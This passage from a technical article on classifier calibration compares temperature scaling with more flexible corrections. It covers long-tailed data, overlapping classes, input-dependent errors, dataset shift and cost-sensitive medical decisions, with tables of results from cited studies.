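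Suppose a correction leaves every confidence unchanged but raises the true class's share of the remaining probability from 0.5 to 0.6 on misclassified images. ECE doesn't change at all. The log loss of each misclassified image falls by log 1.2, or 0.18, and the effect on the average depends on how many there are:

| Network | Test error | Reduction in average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6% | 0.011 |
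| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 28% | 0.051 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 45% | 0.082 |

Better probabilities for the lower-ranked classes therefore make little difference even to log loss when a network is accurate. This may help explain why the variants differ much more on the LeNets than on the ResNets.

ECE hides some of the gains in CalArena's image experiments, where temperature scaling came much closer to structured matrix scaling on ECE than on the Brier score. Part of that difference may come from changed class predictions, since structured matrix scaling also raised accuracy.

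On many individual networks, though, the methods are also close on log loss or the Brier score, and the limits of ECE can't explain that.

### Solvers and tuning

Implementation can create or hide differences between methods. The fault in the original temperature scaling code made that method, the simplest one, look worse than it was, and stopping the optimization before it converges can make vector scaling look better.

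Penalty settings matter even more. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, switching between fixed and tuned penalties in Dirichlet calibration changed the log loss about 100 times as much as switching between vector scaling and structured matrix scaling. When a table compares a tuned method with an untuned one, the difference in scores may therefore come more from the tuning than from the form of the correction.

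Kull and colleagues also averaged five fits for each method that had penalties to tune. Averaging reduces estimation error, so it helps a correction with 10,100 parameters much more than it would help temperature scaling, which has only one. The averaging is a legitimate part of their procedure, but it may account for some of the gain over temperature scaling.

### Why a common factor?

Mattei and Loureiro say the reason for temperature scaling's good performance "remains wide open". They find this performance surprising because even very simple cases generally call for a more complex correction.

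Estimation error and noisy scores explain why extra parameters seldom show a clear gain, but not why a single temperature removes so much of the calibration error. Training can inflate all the logits together, but it need not inflate them equally for easy and difficult images, or for cats and trucks. Even so, the inflation is close to a common factor on many ResNets and DenseNets. LeNet, trained on the same images, needed much more than a temperature, and no one has yet shown which difference between the networks is responsible.

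## Where the extra parameters improve the result

LeNet-5 gains a lot from extra parameters, for reasons that are unclear. In some other cases it is clear why a single temperature falls short, but a more flexible correction is not always the remedy.

### Rare classes

Many real datasets are long-tailed, with many images of a few classes and few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues imitated this by removing 90% of the training images from half the classes of CIFAR-100. On test images from the reduced classes, the network's average confidence was 72.8% but its accuracy was only 39.6%. On the other classes, the figures were 90.9% and 84.1%. A single temperature can't close both the 33-point gap and the 7-point gap.

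They then cut the small classes to 5% of their normal size and grouped the test images by predicted class. A single temperature improved calibration for the large classes but worsened it for the small ones. Using a separate temperature for each predicted class improved calibration for both.

Raising the temperature hurts the classes with the largest overconfidence. Both results can hold, probably because overconfidence was measured by true class and the harm from a higher temperature by predicted class. A network that has seen many dogs and few wolves will label many wolf pictures "dog" with high confidence, so it is overconfident on pictures of wolves. But it predicts "wolf" only when the evidence is strong, so those predictions may already be reliable, and a higher temperature would then make them underconfident.

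If the classes look the same as in training and only their frequencies change, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction:

$$q_k \propto p_k \cdot \frac{\text{new frequency of class } k}{\text{training frequency of class } k}$$

Correcting for a change in class frequencies means adding an offset to each class's logit. Suppose dogs were ten times as common as wolves in training, and a network calibrated for those frequencies gives "dog" a probability of 0.8. If the two animals are equally common in the test images, the odds of "dog" fall from 4 to 0.4, and its probability falls to 0.29. Subtracting 2.30 from the dog logit makes this correction. No temperature can do the same, because the correction changes the predicted class and temperature scaling never does.

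Vector scaling can learn such per-class offsets, but only if class frequencies in the calibration images match those the classifier will meet in use. If the calibration set is as unbalanced as the training set, vector scaling fits the unbalanced frequencies, and extra parameters only make it fit them more closely.

Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, studied this case, with unbalanced calibration sets and balanced test sets. They kept a single temperature but weighted the calibration images differently in the log loss. They gave images of common classes a weight of 1. For each rare class, they used similar common classes to estimate how its image features would be distributed if it had more examples. They then weighted each of its images by the ratio of the estimated density to the observed one, within limits of 0.3 and 5.

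The table gives the ECE on balanced test images. The imbalance is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest:

| Dataset and network | Imbalance | Uncorrected | Single temperature | Ensemble temperature scaling | Single temperature, weighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10 | 8.39% | 2.23% | 1.64% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 50 | 17.36% | 7.65% | 8.04% | 3.99% |
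| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 100 | 21.79% | 12.24% | 12.16% | 9.84% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 10 | 20.38% | 2.50% | 2.10% | 1.50% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | long-tailed version | 10.18% | 6.72% | 6.06% | 3.45% |

Weighting the images lowered the ECE on ImageNet by a further 3.27 points, compared with 0.66 points for the ensemble's two extra parameters. However, the weights depend on Chen and Su's assumption that the class probabilities for a given image stay the same when the class frequencies change, which Bayes' rule contradicts for any ambiguous image.

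The classes that need separate temperatures have little data for fitting them. If the largest CIFAR-100 class has 500 images and the smallest has 50, setting aside a fifth of the data for calibration leaves only ten images for the smallest class. *Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) argues that temperatures for rare classes generalise poorly for this reason. Tying the temperatures to class frequency is one way around this problem. *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) did this and improved on a single temperature on three long-tailed datasets.

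Chakraborty and colleagues report a much larger benefit from a flexible correction. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance of 10, their quantile-based temperature lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 19.53% to 3.76%, while a single temperature lowered it only to 19.23%. The single-temperature result is hard to reconcile with the table above, where a single temperature removed almost all of a similar error at the same imbalance. A high enough temperature can bring average confidence down to the network's accuracy, so the single temperature they used was probably far from the best one for the test images. Their results on long-tailed ImageNet are also hard to interpret, because for four of the five networks the uncorrected ECE is identical to the figure for ordinary ImageNet.

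### Overlapping classes

Some images are equally likely to belong to either of two classes, so the right prediction is 0.5 for each. But a network trained until it fits every label becomes certain of whichever label each training image happened to have. Chidambaram and Ge (2023) proved in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that a single temperature can't correct this overconfidence.

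Suppose there are 100 classes, and pictures of two of them, huskies and malamutes, are indistinguishable. A new picture resembles a training image labelled "husky", so the network gives "husky" a high logit and the other 99 classes low logits of about the same size. In fact the picture shows a malamute half the time. If the scaled confidence is r, each of the other classes gets (1 − r)/99, and the expected log loss is

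$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log r - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-r}{99}$$

The loss is lowest at r = 0.5, where it is 2.99. The confidence is now correct, but "malamute" gets a probability of only 0.005, because temperature scaling spreads the remaining half of the probability evenly over the other 99 classes. The ideal prediction would have a loss of 0.69. The difference is ½ log(K − 1), or 2.30 with 100 classes and 3.45 with 1,000.

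The theorem extends this to classes that overlap only partly. If at least a share 1 − α of each overlapping class lies in the overlap, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the scaled predictions is at least

$$c\left(1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{K}\right)\log K$$

for some constant c. The error of a uniform guess also grows in proportion to log K, which is why Chidambaram and Ge describe temperature scaling as asymptotically no better than random here. The bound holds even for the ideal temperature, chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities. It rests on these assumptions:

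- On every training image, the logit of the labelled class is more than log K above all the others, which differ from one another by no more than a constant.
- Near the training images in the overlap, the logit of the labelled class barely changes.
- The classes are about equally common, and a fixed share of them overlap, each with only a few others.
- There are many classes, and the number of training images grows as a high power of K.

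The required gap between logits is realistic. For a ResNeXt-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the largest logit on the training images averaged 18.6 and the second largest averaged 5.5. The difference is 13.1, compared with 4.6 for log 100.

Chidambaram and Ge propose changing how the network is trained. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages it from being certain everywhere. They proved that, under some further assumptions about the data, a version of Mixup that blends more than two images keeps the error below a constant, however much the classes overlap.

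Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. They paired up the classes of CIFAR-10 and gave half the training images the label of the paired class. The test log loss was 5.95 with temperature scaling and 1.77 with Mixup. But giving every class a probability of 0.1 would result in a log loss of 2.30, so the fitted temperature can't have been close to the best one. The same problem appears on CIFAR-100 without added label noise, where the loss was 5.50 and equal probabilities would give 4.61. Chidambaram and Ge followed the implementation of Guo and colleagues, whose original code often failed to reach the minimum.

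The theorem doesn't cover corrections with more parameters. In the example, matrix scaling could give "husky" and "malamute" the same score, based on the sum of their logits, so that each gets about half the probability regardless of which logit is higher. That would work if every picture of the two breeds were ambiguous. If some clear pictures had the same logits as the ambiguous ones, matrix scaling would wrongly split the probability for the clear ones too.

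### Errors that depend on the kind of input

A network can be overconfident on one kind of image and underconfident on another, even when it gives both the same logits. Suppose a two-class network gives a probability of 0.73 to three equal-sized groups of images, and the true probabilities are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. The true probabilities average 0.70, so the predictions look almost calibrated, even though they are 23 points too high for the first group and 15 points too low for the third.

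A method can correct the differences between the groups only if it uses the input as well as the logits, because these differences are part of the refinement error.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a way to find such groups without knowing in advance what they are. They define the local error at an input x as

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,\bigr]$$

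where f is the model's probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A negative value means overconfidence. A single outcome says little about δ, so they average Y − f over similar examples, giving the closest ones the most weight.

The difficulty is deciding which examples count as similar. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small network to place the examples in a space where these local averages are as far from zero as possible. If overconfident and underconfident examples were neighbours, their errors would cancel and the averages would be close to zero, so training separates them. A penalty on sparsely populated neighbourhoods stops the network from isolating single examples and fitting noise.

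On artificial data with three groups like those above, the estimated local error had a correlation of 0.95 with the true local error, even though the usual plot of accuracy against confidence showed almost no miscalibration. In 18 of the 48 combinations of 12 language models and four benchmarks, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than overall, and that region contained an average of 41% of the test examples.

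Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration but were less reliable within individual regions, and they often made well-calibrated regions worse. Correcting each prediction by its estimated local error improved calibration in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions. In the worst region, this correction outperformed isotonic regression by a larger margin when the error varied more between inputs.

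These experiments used language models and yes-or-no outcomes, so they don't show how common such regions are in image classification. The nearest equivalent for images is a temperature computed from the network's internal features. Joy and colleagues found that this could improve on a single temperature.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

A correction is fitted to the relationship between confidence and accuracy on the calibration images. Blur or noise changes that relationship, usually by lowering accuracy more than confidence. Suppose the log-odds of a two-class network are 1.5 times too large on clean photographs and 3 times too large on blurred ones. If the log-odds are 3, the true probability is 0.88 for a clean photograph and 0.73 for a blurred one. A temperature of 1.5 gives 0.88 for both. A correction with a million parameters would also give 0.88 for both if its only input were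 the logits and it were fitted only to clean photographs.

Karandikar and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that temperature scaling can be ineffective when the data change. More recent tests give mixed results on whether flexible corrections fare worse.

Chen and Su applied corrections fitted on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and corrections fitted on CIFAR-10 to corrupted versions of newly collected images of the same classes. The training and calibration sets were again unbalanced. The table gives the ECE:

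| Fitted on | Imbalance | Tested on | Uncorrected | Single temperature | Ensemble temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | House numbers | 5.75% | 6.76% | 6.94% | 4.51% |
| Handwritten digits | 50 | House numbers | 2.32% | 3.95% | 3.33% | 12.15% |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | House numbers | 16.06% | 7.20% | 11.62% | 22.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Corrupted images | 48.31% | 32.77% | 31.07% | 32.29% |
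| CIFAR-10 | 100 | Corrupted images | 58.22% | 43.01% | 43.00% | 43.34% |

Isotonic regression, the most flexible method, was the worst by a wide margin at two levels of imbalance on the house numbers and the best at the third. The choice of method made little difference on the corrupted images, where every correction left an ECE above 30%.

Chakraborty and colleagues fitted corrections on clean CIFAR-100 images and applied them to increasingly corrupted ones. For a Vision Transformer, the ECEs were:

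| Correction | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.79% | 15.66% | 22.55% | 32.96% |
| Single temperature | 9.43% | 13.85% | 19.92% | 29.27% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.67% | 13.78% | 15.63% | 20.55% |
| Quantile-based temperature | 2.26% | 3.35% | 5.42% | 9.89% |

The more flexible corrections did better than a single temperature at every level of corruption, though the single temperature was already performing suspiciously badly on clean images. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute their method's success to its use of ranks, which don't change if corruption rescales all the logits. But the method ranks each new image against the calibration images, so corruption that lowers every confidence also lowers every rank. This may be the real advantage, because the rule gives lower-ranked images a higher temperature and so corrects more strongly when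 the network becomes less sure.

The versions of the rule that bend at several quantiles, which barely changed the ECE on clean images, give a cleaner test of flexibility because they differ only in the number of parameters:

| Temperature rule | Clean | Long-tailed, imbalance 100 | Corrupted, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.26% | 8.37% | 9.89% |
| 2 segments | 2.25% | 8.44% | 10.14% |
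| 4 segments | 2.24% | 8.68% | 10.28% |
| 10 segments | 2.25% | 8.76% | 10.64% |

Extra segments did slight but steady harm on the long-tailed and corrupted images.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) covers natural changes in the data on eight classification tasks. Methods designed for changed data were not necessarily much better than simpler corrections, and improving calibration on changed data often worsened it on the original data. The most robust corrections were those also fitted using a small number of images unrelated to the task. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

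Liang and colleagues also adapt the correction to new images. They set the temperature for each test image by matching the confidence of the original CLIP model, so they need no calibration set that could go out of date. They tested the method on four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions, and averaged the predictions over altered copies of each image. The tuned model's average ECE fell from 11.90% to 5.38%, and its accuracy rose from 60.74% to 62.95%.

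### Decisions that use every probability

A system that accepts confident predictions and sends the rest to a person needs only the probability of the top class. Other decisions depend on the probability of a class that is unlikely but harmful to miss. ECE seldom includes that probability, because it uses only the top class's.

Suppose a network classifies skin photographs as mole, keratosis (a harmless growth) or melanoma. For one group of patients it predicts (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), while the true frequencies are (0.70, 0.10, 0.20). The top label is perfectly calibrated. If missing a melanoma costs 100 units and a biopsy costs 15, a biopsy is worthwhile when the probability of melanoma exceeds 0.15:

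| Correction | Mole | Keratosis | Melanoma | Biopsy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | No |
| Temperature of 1.67 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | No |
| An offset for each class | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Yes |

Without a biopsy, the expected cost per patient is 0.20 × 100 = 20, so following the uncorrected network costs 5 units more per patient than necessary. The temperature that minimises log loss for this group is 1.67, but applying it makes the correct probability for "mole" wrong and still leads to the wrong decision. Even a more flexible map that keeps the class order would fail if it left "mole" at 0.70, because melanoma would have to stay below keratosis, and therefore below 0.15, half of the remaining probability.

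Vector scaling solves the problem with offsets of 0, −0.92 and 1.39, provided the same bias affects the other patients. It also needs enough calibration data. With 50 images from this group, the measured melanoma rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, more than the 5-point gap between the true rate of 20% and the threshold of 15%. With 400 images, the standard error falls to 2 points.
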